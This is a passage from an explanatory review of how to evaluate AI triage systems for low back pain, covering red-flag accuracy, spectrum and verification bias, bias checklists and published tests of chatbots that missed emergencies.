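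### Cauda equina syndrome

Single questions also do poorly at detecting cauda equina syndrome, the condition that allows the least delay. *What is the diagnostic accuracy of red flags* (2019), by Dionne and colleagues, combined seven studies, with 569 patients in total, that compared signs and symptoms of the syndrome with MRI findings. They could pool data on seven features, including urinary retention, incontinence and numbness in the saddle area (the groin, buttocks and inner thighs). The pooled sensitivities ran from 19% to 43%, and the specificities from 62% to 88%. At the primary care base rate of 80 cases per 100,000, a system that relied on the most sensitive of these features would miss about 46 of the 80.

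A "yes" is not very informative either. *Diagnosis Value of Patient Evaluation Components Applicable in Primary Care Settings* cites a pooled likelihood ratio of 1.73 for saddle numbness from Dionne and colleagues, with an interval from 0.98 to 3.08. That interval just includes 1, which would mean the symptom has no diagnostic value. Dionne and colleagues still advise a prompt scan for anyone who has these features, which is reasonable given the harm a delay can cause.

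Two hospital studies give separate figures for what the patient reports and what an examiner finds. Raison, Alwan and colleagues (2014), in *The Reliability of Red Flags in Spinal Cord Compression*, reviewed 206 people admitted from an emergency department with acute back pain. Scans showed compression of the spinal cord or cauda equina in 32 of them. Wood and colleagues published figures for their scanned patients, and the table uses their wider definition of compression. The likelihood ratios are calculated from the sensitivities and specificities.

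| Finding | Study | Sensitivity | Specificity | Likelihood ratio if present | Likelihood ratio if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saddle numbness | Raison and colleagues | 27% | 87% | 2.1 | 0.84 |
| Bladder or bowel trouble | Raison and colleagues | 65% | 73% | 2.4 | 0.48 |
| Altered saddle feeling | Wood and colleagues | 48% | 59% | 1.2 | 0.88 |
| Bladder symptoms | Wood and colleagues | 78% | 22% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
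| Pain in both legs | Wood and colleagues | 67% | 60% | 1.7 | 0.55 |
| No ankle reflex on either side | Wood and colleagues | 40% | 86% | 2.8 | 0.70 |

The largest series had similar results. In *Determination of potential risk characteristics for cauda equina compression*, Angus, Curtis-Lopez and colleagues examined the notes of 996 patients who had an MRI scan for suspected cauda equina syndrome at a hospital in Salford, England, between 2014 and 2018. The scans showed compression in 111 patients, of whom 109 had an operation. The odds of compression were 2.2 times as high in patients with pain in both legs, 1.8 times as high in those who had lost feeling in the skin supplied by a particular nerve, and 2.9 times as high in those with no reflex in either ankle. The result of a rectal examination, a traditional part of the assessment, was not related to the diagnosis.

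Triage software loses little by being unable to perform a rectal examination. However, absent reflexes were among the strongest signs in both large series, and patients at home cannot reliably test their own reflexes. Of the symptoms a patient can report, pain in both legs was the strongest indicator in the two series.

Bladder symptoms may still matter despite the results in the table. Everyone in Wood and colleagues' study had a scan because doctors already suspected the syndrome, often because of bladder trouble, so the symptom was as common in those without compression as in those with it. Among ordinary back-pain patients it would be much rarer, and a "yes" would probably be stronger evidence of compression. Studies that select patients this way also leave out people with the syndrome whose symptoms did not alarm a doctor, so they cannot show how many people with the syndrome have no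 red flags.

### Spinal infection

There are no usable accuracy figures for infection. Yusuf, Finucane and Selfe (2019), in *Red flags for the early detection of spinal infection*, planned to measure the accuracy of the red flags but had to abandon the plan because they found only two relevant studies. One reported fever, spinal pain and nerve problems only as a group, and the other contained too few infections. The paper instead describes 2,224 known cases from 40 papers. Fever was present in 55% of these cases, diabetes in 18% and injected drug use in 9%.

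Such figures give a rough idea of sensitivity but can't be used to estimate specificity, because everyone in the sample had an infection. They also come mostly from hospital patients, whose illness may have been more advanced than at first contact. Yusuf and colleagues cite one study in which a group of risk factors, including diabetes, injected drug use and cancer, had a sensitivity of 98%, far higher than that of symptoms. This suggests asking about risk factors as well as fever, but it is a single study, and they think infection is too rare for a forward-looking accuracy study to be practical. Evaluators will therefore have no published benchmark for whether a system detects infection adequately.

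### The dispute over screening

Some researchers conclude that clinicians should stop using red flags to screen people with back pain. They point out that screening properly means testing people without symptoms, and people with back pain already have one. More importantly, they argue that a screening test must be able to rule a disease out, and that red flags can't because the likelihood ratios for negative answers are too close to 1. They add that definitions vary, that guidelines disagree about which flags to use, and that the many false alarms lead to unnecessary scans. They would rather watch patients closely over time and use red flags to predict how patients will fare.

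Finucane and colleagues accept much of this criticism but keep red flags. They tell clinicians to consider them in combination, together with the patient's age, sex, other illnesses, symptom progression and response to treatment. This advice is based partly on published studies and partly on a panel of 100 experts from 19 countries, who scored statements about red flags from 1 to 9, with a median of 7 or more counting as agreement. The scores measure expert opinion and don't show whether clinicians who follow the framework find more serious cases.

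The critics are right that a negative answer to most single questions does little to rule out a serious cause. The four cancer answers above left about two-thirds of the original odds in place. But the critics weaken their case by stressing that a negative answer lowers the probability of a fracture by less than one percentage point, because when the base rate is 1%, even a perfect test can't lower it by more than one point. Some questions also do better. In one study that Downie and colleagues include, being 64 or younger had a likelihood ratio of 0.3 for fracture, which cuts a 1% risk to about 0.3%.

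The framework's argument depends on combining flags, and the effect of combining them depends on the rule. A system can escalate only patients who have several flags, or anyone who has at least one from a short list. The table applies three rules to the earlier 100,000 patients, of whom 500 have cancer. The first two rows use the spine centre's results. The third uses a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 60%, which Notarangelo and colleagues quote from an earlier review.

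| Escalate if the patient has | Patients escalated | Cancers found | Cancers missed | Unnecessary escalations per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both past cancer and unexplained weight loss | about 210 | 13 | 487 | 16 |
| Past cancer | about 4,540 | 160 | 340 | 27 |
| Any of: past cancer, weight loss, age over 50, no improvement after a month | 40,300 | 500 | 0 | 80 |

Notarangelo and colleagues describe the four flags in the third row only as a combination. The sensitivity of 100% only makes sense if one flag is enough, because few cancer patients have lost weight and a rule requiring all four flags would miss the rest. They treat the figure as indirect evidence because they did not examine the original patient data. The specificity will be lower wherever patients are older. At the spine centre, age over 50 alone would have escalated 67% of patients without cancer.

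Red flags can therefore rule out cancer fairly well, but only with a rule so broad that it escalates at least 40% of patients. Requiring several flags at once picks out a few patients at much higher risk. At the spine centre, patients with both past cancer and weight loss had about ten times the usual odds of cancer, but there were hardly any of them. Combinations do add information, as the framework holds, but the critics are right that the ones most likely to impress a clinician will miss nearly everyone with cancer.

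The critics' proposal and the framework differ less in practice than they seem to. Both involve treating a low-risk patient without an immediate scan and continuing to watch, the first through close monitoring and the second through follow-up and advice about warning signs. That suits cancer, which often gives weeks of notice, but is poorly suited to cauda equina syndrome. The critics' proposal gives little help with a patient who may lose bladder function within a day. For that condition, the sensible course is to escalate on weak evidence and accept many negative scans.

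### Agreement with a list

A program can ask every question on a list, whereas a hurried, tired or embarrassed clinician may skip some, but this does not make the questions any better at detecting disease. If a rule escalates patients with past cancer or weight loss and catches 38% of cancers, a program that applies it perfectly will also catch 38%. It will catch fewer if patients misunderstand the questions or the program misreads some answers. If these errors miss one in ten of the patients the rule would otherwise catch, sensitivity falls to 34%.

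Evaluators can easily overlook this, because checking a system against a guideline is simpler than checking it against diagnoses. They write down what the guideline recommends for each test case and count how often the system does the same. This shows whether the programmers implemented the guideline correctly, and a system that fails has a fault that someone should fix. But a system could pass while missing most of the patients with the disease.

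Suppose 100 patients with spinal cancer use two systems, and the list flags 36 of them, as at the spine centre. System A follows the list exactly, so it agrees with the list in all 100 cases and misses 64 cancers. System B escalates the same 36 patients, plus 20 whose accounts show some other pattern, such as pain that has steadily worsened for weeks. It agrees with the list in only 80 cases but misses fewer cancers, 44. An evaluator who scored agreement with the list would rank System A first, although System B would be safer for these patients. The evaluator would have to test System B on people without cancer to learn whether it also raises more false alarms.

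Back-pain guidelines also differ on which red flags to use. *Standardized Definition of Red Flags in Musculoskeletal Care* describes a review of 16 guidelines that listed a total of 46 different red flags. Downie and colleagues found that no two of the eight guidelines they examined recommended the same set for fracture or for cancer. A system that agrees perfectly with one of those eight must therefore disagree with the others, and a high agreement score may mean only that the developers and evaluators chose the same guideline.

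To measure how well a system detects serious causes, evaluators need a reference standard that does not use the red flags, such as a scan or a diagnosis during follow-up. They also need to include patients who had a serious disease but no red flags, because a list-based system is bound to miss them. If a clinician labels the test cases "urgent" or "not urgent" by checking for red flags, the test measures only agreement with the red-flag list, even though it may look like a comparison with expert opinion.

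### How well clinicians do

Developers often compare triage systems with clinicians, and two back-pain studies measured how well clinicians detect serious causes. In the Sydney study, clinicians identified 5 of 11 serious cases (45%), although with so few cases the true share could be very different. They raised false alarms about only 6 of the 1,161 patients without a serious cause. Verhagen and colleagues describe an emergency-department study of 482 patients, seven of whom had cancer. Clinicians there suspected cancer in 20 patients and were right about three. In both studies, clinicians found fewer than half of the serious cases, but their suspicion was strong evidence of a serious cause.

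In the emergency study, asking about a history of cancer would have caught more cancers than clinical judgement did. All seven patients with cancer had such a history. Downie and colleagues' 33% figure comes from the same study and implies that about 21 patients had one. Escalating all of them would have caught all seven cancers. The clinicians suspected cancer in almost the same number of people and caught three. Seven cases are too few to prove that the question is better, and at the American walk-in clinic it would have caught only 4 of 13 cancers. Still, even a simple system can do better than clinicians on some groups of patients.

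These figures are a poor standard for judging automated triage. A system that found 45% of serious cases could claim to match the Sydney clinicians while missing more than half. A claim to beat them can mean just as little if it leaves out false alarms. With the 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity of the earlier example, a system in Sydney would find about 10 of the 11 serious cases but escalate around 240 people, whereas the clinicians diagnosed a serious cause in 11 people. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many unnecessary escalations are acceptable to avoid one miss.

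The Sydney clinicians also had a different task, which was to give a diagnosis. A clinician who writes "simple back pain" can still ask the patient to return in three days. Under the definition of a miss used here, some of the six cases they did not identify might have counted as escalated if the clinician had arranged a review soon enough. The clinicians could also examine the patient. A fairer comparison would give the system and a group of clinicians the same patients, ask both to choose how soon each patient should be seen, and judge both against the same later diagnoses.

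## Choosing patients for the test

A fair test compares the system's decisions with patients' later diagnoses, so evaluators need patients whose diagnoses they can find out. How they choose those patients can change the measured sensitivity by tens of percentage points, even when the system stays the same.

### Four sources of test cases

| Test cases | What they can estimate | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
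| Consecutive patients | Base rate, sensitivity, specificity and predictive values | Very large numbers, and follow-up of everyone |
| Past records of confirmed cases | Sensitivity | Gaps in the notes, and too many clear-cut cases |
| Enriched set (known cases added to ordinary patients) | Sensitivity and specificity | Ill and well patients come from different places |
| Vignettes (written descriptions of patients) | Whether the system follows a rule and answers consistently | The writer decides how obvious each case is |

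Consecutive patients, meaning everyone who contacts a service with back pain over some period, have the same mix of conditions that the system will handle in use. But very few of them are seriously ill. Cochrane's *Physician use of red flags to screen for cancer* covers six primary-care studies with 6,622 patients, of whom 21 had a spinal tumour. Cauda equina syndrome is rarer still, at 15 to 80 cases per 100,000 patients, so evaluators would need between 62,500 and 333,000 patients to collect 50 cases.

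Records of confirmed cases are much quicker to collect, but they contain only what someone wrote down. *The use of red flags during the referral chain of patients* examined the notes of 389 people who had surgery for cancer that had spread to the spine. On average, each healthcare provider had documented only 36.9% of five red flags before the diagnosis. Night pain was documented in 8.5% of cases. When a flag was documented, it was recorded as present 90.3% of the time, so clinicians seldom recorded a "no". A blank for night pain may mean that the patient slept well or that nobody asked, so a system that reads every blank as "no" may record a denial that the patient never gave.

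An enriched set adds known cases to a sample of ordinary patients. Galliker and colleagues describe an example from a San Diego emergency department involving spinal epidural abscess, a pocket of pus next to the spinal cord. The researchers combined patients seen for spine pain over nine months with abscess cases from 14 years of hospital records. This design lets researchers estimate sensitivity from the known cases and specificity from the ordinary patients.

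An enriched test set cannot provide predictive values, because the evaluators chose the share of ill patients. *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, a teaching text from the University of California, San Francisco, makes this point about all studies that sample ill and well patients separately. If a test set contains 200 people with cauda equina syndrome and 800 without, a system with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity would escalate 180 people with the syndrome and 160 without, so 53% of the escalated patients would have it. At a base rate of 0.08%, the same system would escalate 72 people with the syndrome and 19,984 without per 100,000, and only 0.36% of the escalated patients would have it.

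Vignettes are cheap, and nobody is harmed if the system gets one wrong. They also let the evaluator change one detail, such as the patient's age or choice of words, and check whether the advice changes, which real patients do not allow. But they cannot show how often the system misses real cases, because a clinician who writes a case of cauda equina syndrome will usually mention the numb groin, and a real patient may not.

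### Spectrum bias

Spectrum bias is the error that arises when the mix of cases used to test a system differs from the mix it handles in practice. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) traces the idea to Ransohoff and Feinstein, who warned in 1978 that studies with too narrow a range of ill or well people could misrepresent how a test performs in practice.

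Take a system that catches 95% of obvious cases and 40% of subtle ones. If 80% of the ill patients in the test set are obvious cases, the measured sensitivity is

0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 40% = 76% + 8% = 84%.

In a clinic where only 30% of the ill patients are obvious cases, it is

0.30 × 95% + 0.70 × 40% = 28.5% + 28% = 56.5%.

The same system misses 16 of every 100 ill patients in the test and about 43 in the clinic.

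Evaluators can reduce this problem by reporting the two sensitivities separately, so that each clinic can weight them by its own mix of cases. They need to define "obvious" before they run the test. For cauda equina syndrome, a case could count as obvious if the patient needs a catheter, as about a third of patients in the Scottish count did. The share was probably lower when those patients first sought help. A test set built from patients with complete bladder failure would therefore make the system look considerably better than it is.

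The choice of patients without the disease also affects a test's measured accuracy. Usher-Smith and colleagues give an invented example of a test for bacterial infection in people with coughs and colds. The first study compares 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 people from an orthopaedic clinic, who have no reason to have similar symptoms, and finds that sensitivity and specificity are both 97%. The second study uses the general population and finds a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%. If 10% of a family doctor's patients with these symptoms have a bacterial infection, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection by the first study's figures and 50% by the second's. An evaluation of back-pain triage has the same weakness if its patients without serious disease are young people with pulled muscles. People with sciatica, constipation from opiates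 or an old cancer are more likely to be wrongly flagged.

Spectrum effects usually make a system miss a larger share of ill patients when it moves from hospital to primary care. In simulations, Usher-Smith and colleagues found that sensitivity tends to fall and specificity to rise as a disease becomes less common, because more of the ill people are close to the borderline between ill and well. They also cite a review of 23 meta-analyses that found a statistically significant link between prevalence and accuracy in about a third of them. The effect is therefore common but not universal, and nobody can correct for it by formula without knowing the mix of patients.

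Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999) measured the effect of design flaws across 184 studies of 218 diagnostic tests. Studies that compared patients already known to have the condition with a separate healthy group gave diagnostic odds ratios about three times as high as studies of ordinary clinical populations. The diagnostic odds ratio is the likelihood ratio for a positive result divided by the ratio for a negative one, and a threefold difference can make a mediocre test look good.

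### "Have you ever had cancer?" in five places

Several studies of back pain have asked patients about past cancer, so their results can be compared across settings. The last column of the table uses each study's likelihood ratio to calculate the risk of cancer after a "yes" for the same patient, whose risk was 0.5% before answering.

| Setting | Patients in the study | Likelihood ratio for "yes" (95% interval) | Risk after "yes" |
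|---|---|---|---|
| Primary care, American walk-in clinic | People with back pain | 15 (6 to 38) | 7% |
| Emergency department, United States | Patients who had a spinal X-ray | 28 (17 to 45) | 12% |
| Emergency department, Finland | Back pain without injury | 5.9 (1.9 to 17.7) | 3% |
| MRI centre | Patients referred by general practitioners | about 6 | 3% |
| University spine centre | Patients who filled in a questionnaire | 7.3 (5.7 to 9.3) | 3.5% |

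A system that escalated anyone with a risk above 5% would escalate this patient if its developers had used the walk-in clinic's figure, but reassure the patient if they had used the spine centre's. The question's sensitivity was similar in the two places, at 31% in the clinic and 32% in the spine centre. But among people without cancer, about 2% at the clinic had a history of cancer, compared with 4.4% at the spine centre, which halved the likelihood ratio there. The spine centre's patients were older, which probably explains much of this difference, since older people have had more time to develop cancer.

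Chance could account for some of the other differences. The clinic's figure is based on 13 patients with cancer, and its wide interval includes the estimates from the American emergency department and the spine centre. The Finnish and MRI-centre estimates lie at or just below that interval's lower end. Only the estimates from the American emergency department and the spine centre clearly differ from each other, because their intervals do not overlap.

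It is unclear which warning sign the American emergency figure of 28 describes. Downie and colleagues say it was a history of cancer, but Galliker and colleagues say it was a history of cancer, a clinician's suspicion of cancer, or both. If the second description is right, the figure partly measures the doctors' skill, which a questionnaire could not reproduce. The study also included only patients whom doctors had sent for an X-ray. Doctors are more likely to X-ray someone with past cancer, so a patient with a hidden tumour and no such history could have gone home without entering the study. That may be why all seven patients with cancer in the study had the warning sign.

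### Verification bias

Almost every test of a triage system has a similar problem. Patients the system escalates get scans, while those it reassures go home, including most of the patients whose condition it missed. The resulting error is called verification bias, and it arises when the system's own decision affects who gets checked by the reference standard. Alonzo (2014), in *Verification Bias*, credits the term to Begg and Greenes, who described the problem in 1983 and worked out a correction.

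Suppose again that 10,000 people use a system and 100 have a serious cause. This system escalates only 60 of the 100, along with 1,980 people who have nothing serious. The testers follow up every escalated patient but can follow up only a random tenth of the 7,960 others, and they find 4 of the 40 misses. If they calculate sensitivity from only the patients they followed up, they get 60 ÷ 64, or 94%. That is higher than the 90% in the earlier example, even though the earlier system missed only 10 patients.

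The same error makes specificity look much lower. The testers checked 1,980 well people who were escalated and 792 who were not, so the apparent specificity is 792 ÷ 2,772, or 29%, when the true figure is 80%.

The correction counts each followed-up patient as many times as the number of patients they represent. The testers followed up one in ten of the reassured patients, so each reassured patient they followed up counts ten times.

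| | Followed up | Serious cause found | No serious cause | Weight | Estimated serious | Estimated not serious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 2,040 | 60 | 1,980 | 1 | 60 | 1,980 |
| Not escalated | 796 | 4 | 792 | 10 | 40 | 7,920 |

The estimates are now correct, with sensitivity at 60 ÷ (60 + 40), or 60%, and specificity at 7,920 ÷ 9,900, or 80%. In general, if the system escalates E ill patients and the testers find m misses in a random fraction f of the patients it reassured, the estimated sensitivity is E ÷ (E + m ÷ f).

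Predictive values need no correction here. Of the 796 reassured patients in the sample, 792 (99.5%) were well, the same proportion as in the whole group. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* adds the condition that only the test result may decide who gets checked. If doctors also use other information about the patient, the predictive values become biased as well.

In Alonzo's example from real data, 487 people came to an emergency department with chest pain and had a stress echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart under exertion. Doctors checked the coronary arteries directly in 62.5% of those with a positive result but only 6.9% of those with a negative one. The sensitivity for coronary artery disease was 74.1% among the checked patients and 24.0% after Begg and Greenes' correction.

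The corrected sensitivity of 24% assumes that the 28 checked patients with negative results resembled the 379 whom nobody checked. But doctors chose those 28, presumably because something about them was worrying, and 15 of them turned out to have the disease. If the unchecked patients were less likely to have it, the true sensitivity was higher than 24%. Without any assumption about the unchecked patients, the data are consistent with any sensitivity from 10% to 83%. Testers can avoid this problem by checking a random sample instead of relying on doctors to choose whom to check.

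### What the weighting costs

Weighting removes the bias, but the estimate still depends on a handful of patients. In the example, four missed patients represent 40. Another random tenth might have included two misses, for an estimated sensitivity of 75%, or six, for 50%. About 97 of 100 such draws would include between one and eight misses, giving estimates from 43% to 86%. Following up all 10,000 patients would narrow the range to about 50% to 70%, the ordinary uncertainty of a sample with 100 ill people.

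Following half of the reassured patients would narrow the range due to sampling alone to between 54% and 68%, but it would mean tracing 3,980 people instead of 796.

Testers can follow fewer patients if they sample unevenly. Suppose 500 of the reassured patients had a weak warning sign, such as pain that has lasted over a month in someone over 50, and that 25 of the 40 misses were among them. The testers could follow all 500 with a weight of 1, and a tenth of the remaining 7,460 with a weight of 10. They would trace 1,246 people, and nearly all such samples would give a sensitivity estimate between 48% and 71%. An even sample of the same size would give about 46% to 82%. The gain depends on how well the warning signs pick out the missed patients, and for cancer most red flags do that poorly.

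This approach, in which every patient gets the system's assessment and a planned sample gets the reference standard, is called two-stage sampling. It works worst for systems that miss the fewest ill patients. If a system escalated 95 of 100 ill patients, a random tenth of the patients it reassured would include none of the five misses 59% of the time (0.9^5), and its estimated sensitivity would be 100%. The simulation study *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* reached the conclusion in its title for studies with few false negatives (misses). Testers who find no misses should report how many reassured patients they followed up, and should not present the weighted 100% as a finding.

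The sample also has to stay random after the testers draw it. If they telephone 796 people and 150 do not answer, some of the 150 may be in hospital with the condition that the system missed. Checking hospital and death records for the whole sample is therefore safer than telephoning. Testers also should not take misses found in other ways, such as through complaints, add them to the sample and multiply them by ten, because nobody drew those patients at random.

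If both the system and a nurse can send patients for a scan, the chance of being checked depends on both decisions, so the weights must account for both. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes a version of Begg and Greenes' method for three screening tests that jointly determine who gets the reference standard.

### Different checks for different patients

Even when testers check everyone, they may give escalated patients an MRI scan and reassured patients a phone call or a search of their records. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* calls this differential verification and warns that using a better check for positive results than for negative ones will overstate both sensitivity and specificity. In its example, a study of lung scans for blood clots, 57 of the 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans had the definitive X-ray test. For the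 other 74, the researchers relied on the absence of any sign of a clot afterwards.

Back-pain research has the same weakness. In a 1985 study of 200 emergency patients, reviewed by Galliker and colleagues, the researcher used X-ray reports for patients who had an X-ray and a phone call two months later for the rest. A call would probably reveal paralysis but could easily miss a fracture that no doctor had seen. Another study in the review, at a Bronx hospital that had restricted spinal X-rays to three indications, came closer to two-stage sampling. Researchers followed a random sample of the patients without an X-ray for more than a year.

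Scanning everyone would treat both groups alike, but it would also find slipped discs and old fractures that have nothing to do with the pain. For cauda equina syndrome, 90 days of hospital records is a workable standard for both groups, because few people with the syndrome will stay out of hospital that long. No such record exists for stable fractures, so testers who want to know the true miss rate will have to X-ray a random sample.

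### Records, labels and training data

Once a doctor suspects cauda equina syndrome, the notes can reveal the diagnosis. They include more questions about the bladder and the skin of the groin, and sometimes the scan request. In the spinal-cancer study, the share of red flags documented rose from 32.2% in primary care to 40.4% in specialist hospitals. A system tested on the later notes has more information than it would have at a patient's first contact.

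Research on epidural abscess may overstate how well a lack of risk factors rules the condition out. In Galliker and colleagues' review, having none of a list of risk factors ruled it out almost perfectly, with likelihood ratios of 0.00 in one study and 0.03 in another. Both studies took their cases from hospital records. Doctors who have found an abscess look hard for its source and write down the diabetes or the infected catheter, but they question other patients with back pain less thoroughly. Evaluators should therefore delete anything added to a record after first contact, including referral letters, test orders and discharge summaries.

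Outcomes are hard to collect, so evaluators may instead ask a panel of clinicians to read each case and decide whether it was urgent. The panel sees only what the system sees, so, like a red-flag list, it can label a tumour without red flags as non-urgent. Adding clinicians makes the labels more consistent but not more correct. A panel is still useful for judging whether the advice was reasonable given the information available, as long as evaluators report that separately from the misses.

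**Test cases in the training data.** Notarangelo and colleagues collected 27 published case reports of back pain caused by cancer. If a language model's training data includes medical journals, it probably contains many of these reports, including the diagnoses, so the model's score on such cases partly measures memory. The safest test cases are unpublished ones from after the model's training data ends. For a model trained on hospital records, developers also need to keep all of a patient's visits in the same set, either training or test, and preferably test at a hospital that supplied no training data.

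Reviewers can easily miss that two studies share patients. Verhagen and colleagues point out that an earlier systematic review of cancer red flags counted the American walk-in clinic as two studies. The researchers there had published results on 621 patients and then kept recruiting until they had 1,975, so the second publication included the first group.

### Missing patients

The people excluded from a study, and so from its estimate, are often those at highest risk. Among the emergency studies that Galliker and colleagues reviewed, one on suspected cauda equina syndrome left out patients with known cancer and people who inject drugs. Another accepted only patients with a local address, which would rule out many homeless people. A third excluded anyone over 65. These exclusions may have suited the studies, but a triage system open to the public will receive all of these people.

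A study can also lose patients after they qualify. Raison and colleagues identified 239 patients but found notes for only 206. Their whole analysis depends on 32 people with compressed nerves, fewer than the 33 whose notes were missing. The loss matters little if notes went missing at random, but if they went with patients transferred for urgent surgery, the study lost some of its most important cases.

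The software equivalent is a person who abandons the questionnaire halfway. People who are in severe pain or read English poorly are more likely to give up, and an analysis of only completed assessments will leave them out. Testers should count everyone who starts, and report sensitivity by age, language and route of access wherever the sample is large enough.

### What the checklists ask

Two kinds of checklist cover these problems. Reporting checklists tell researchers what to disclose, and bias checklists help readers judge what the researchers did.

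STARD, the main reporting checklist for studies of diagnostic accuracy, requires a detailed description of the participants, including how severe the disease was in those who had it, which readers need to know to detect spectrum bias. STARD-AI, the 2025 extension for artificial intelligence, adds or changes 18 items. It covers how researchers obtained and handled their data, how they evaluated the AI system, and what they considered about algorithmic bias and fairness. A study can comply fully and still be badly designed, because the checklist only requires researchers to disclose the design.

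QUADAS-2 is the standard tool for judging bias. Its questions fall into four domains, and each one corresponds to some of the problems above.

| Domain | What the reader has to judge | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Patient selection | Did the study enrol consecutive or random patients, and avoid separate groups of ill and well people and unsuitable exclusions? | Spectrum bias, missing groups |
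| Index test (here, the triage system) | Did the testers run it without knowing the diagnosis, and fix the threshold in advance? | Notes that contain the answer |
| Reference standard | Is it likely to be correct, and did the assessors work without knowing the system's result? | Labels from expert opinion |
| Flow and timing | Did every patient get the same reference standard after a suitable interval, and does the analysis include them all? | Verification bias, lost patients |

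Verhagen and colleagues applied QUADAS-2 to six studies of cancer red flags. They rated three at low risk of bias, two at moderate risk, and one at high risk. The two moderate ratings were mainly because the assessors knew the patients' answers when they judged the diagnosis. The standard was lenient, because a study could earn the best rating with two domains unclear. Downie and colleagues used an older version of the tool and found that studies often handled partial and differential verification badly, or reported too little to judge.

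Two sensible designs for evaluating triage do poorly on QUADAS-2. An enriched test set breaks the rule against sampling ill and well people separately, but it may be the only practical way to collect enough cases of cauda equina syndrome. Two-stage sampling leaves most reassured patients without a reference standard, although weighting corrects for that. Neither design should count heavily against a study that reports its sampling fractions and weighted results. QUADAS-2 also dates from 2011 and has no question about whether a model saw the test cases during training, so anyone using it on a language model has to ask the developers separately. Researchers announced an AI version, QUADAS-AI, in 2021.

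## What tests on written cases have found

Researchers rarely have enough real patients with rare diseases, so most published tests of AI triage use written cases and compare the system's advice with a label that doctors chose beforehand. In tests published in 2026, systems missed anywhere from none of the emergencies to nearly all of them. Much of that variation comes from how the testers wrote the cases and scored the answers.

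### Back-pain records from Beijing

In *Performance of DeepSeek V3.2 and ChatGPT 5.1 in Musculoskeletal Triage*, surgeons at a Beijing teaching hospital tested the two models on the records of 160 orthopaedic outpatients with low back pain. They picked 20 patients with each of eight diagnoses: slipped disc, narrowed spinal canal, ankylosing spondylitis (an inflammatory disease of the spine), fracture of thinned bone, spinal infection, cancer that had spread to the spine, multiple myeloma (a cancer of the bone marrow that weakens bone) and urinary disease. Each model first received a one-sentence complaint and, in a second round, a 33-item questionnaire covering symptoms, medical history and some examination findings.

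With the questionnaire, ChatGPT's triage accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.1% and DeepSeek's from 84.4% to 90.6%. Triage accuracy here meant deciding whether the pain came from the muscles, bones and joints and, if not, naming the right hospital department. The models did not have to choose how soon the patient should be seen. A model that mistook a spinal infection for a slipped disc would still be marked correct, because both are musculoskeletal.

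For the four most dangerous conditions, the surgeons also counted potentially harmful errors, meaning wrong triage answers or diagnoses that could delay treatment. Each cell gives ChatGPT's count, then DeepSeek's.

| Condition (20 patients each) | Correct triage, full questionnaire | Harmful errors, complaint only | Harmful errors, full questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple myeloma | 12 and 11 | 9 and 11 | 8 and 9 |
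| Cancer spread to the spine | 17 and 16 | 16 and 14 | 6 and 9 |
| Spinal infection | 20 and 18 | 11 and 6 | 2 and 8 |
| Fracture | 20 and 20 | 12 and 7 | 0 and 2 |
| All four (80 patients) | 69 and 65 | 48 and 38 | 16 and 28 |

With the full questionnaire, every triage error that either model still made involved a patient with cancer or a spinal infection. ChatGPT triaged 93% of all patients correctly but made a potentially harmful error in 20% of the dangerous cases. DeepSeek made such errors in 35% of the dangerous cases.

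More information made triage worse for cancer that had spread to the spine. DeepSeek placed all 20 of these patients correctly from the complaint alone, but only 16 when it also had the questionnaire. The surgeons suspect that details such as fatigue and persistent pain pushed the models towards myeloma, which a different department treats. Some of these errors may have been harmless, since a blood-cancer specialist would still see the patient promptly. For myeloma itself, only a referral to haematology counted as correct, so a model that suggested oncology got no credit. The 55% and 60% scores for myeloma may therefore be too low. They are also imprecise, since with 20 patients the 95% interval around 60% runs from 39% to 81%.

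The test included no cases of cauda equina syndrome. The set was enriched so that half the patients had one of the four dangerous conditions, so the results cannot give predictive values. All the patients had already reached a hospital clinic, and clinicians had recorded the answers. The questionnaire also included examination findings, such as the result of the straight-leg-raise test, which a person at home would struggle to supply.

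### ChatGPT Health and its missed emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health service for the public, in January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it on 60 vignettes (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). Clinicians had written 30 scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and one with measurements such as blood results added. The researchers ran every vignette under 16 conditions, producing 960 responses. The conditions varied the patient's race and sex, whether something made care hard to reach, and whether a friend or relative had offered an opinion.

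Each response had to give one of four triage levels: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to an emergency department now. Three doctors had set the correct level in advance. For half of the vignettes they accepted either of two neighbouring levels.

When the emergency department was the only correct answer, 33 of 64 responses (52%) advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. All 64 came from four vignettes about two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. The service missed none in a separate set of 128 responses about four classic emergencies: stroke, meningitis, severe allergic reaction and a tear in the main artery.

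The missed cases, unlike the others, were dangerous because of how the illness was likely to progress. Some asthma answers identified the patient's raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of failing breathing, but discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences. A patient with cauda equina syndrome whose bladder has only become sluggish is in a similar position, so a back-pain test needs subtle cases as well as obvious ones.

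Adding measurements raised overall accuracy from 55% to 78%, mostly by preventing needless doctor's visits, but did not reliably reduce missed emergencies. Those misses went from 15 of 32 responses without measurements to 18 of 32 with them, a difference that chance could easily produce. All five misses of ketoacidosis came from the version with blood results. In a vignette about a man with suicidal thoughts, a banner offering a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses based on symptoms alone, but in none of the 16 after the researchers added normal blood results.

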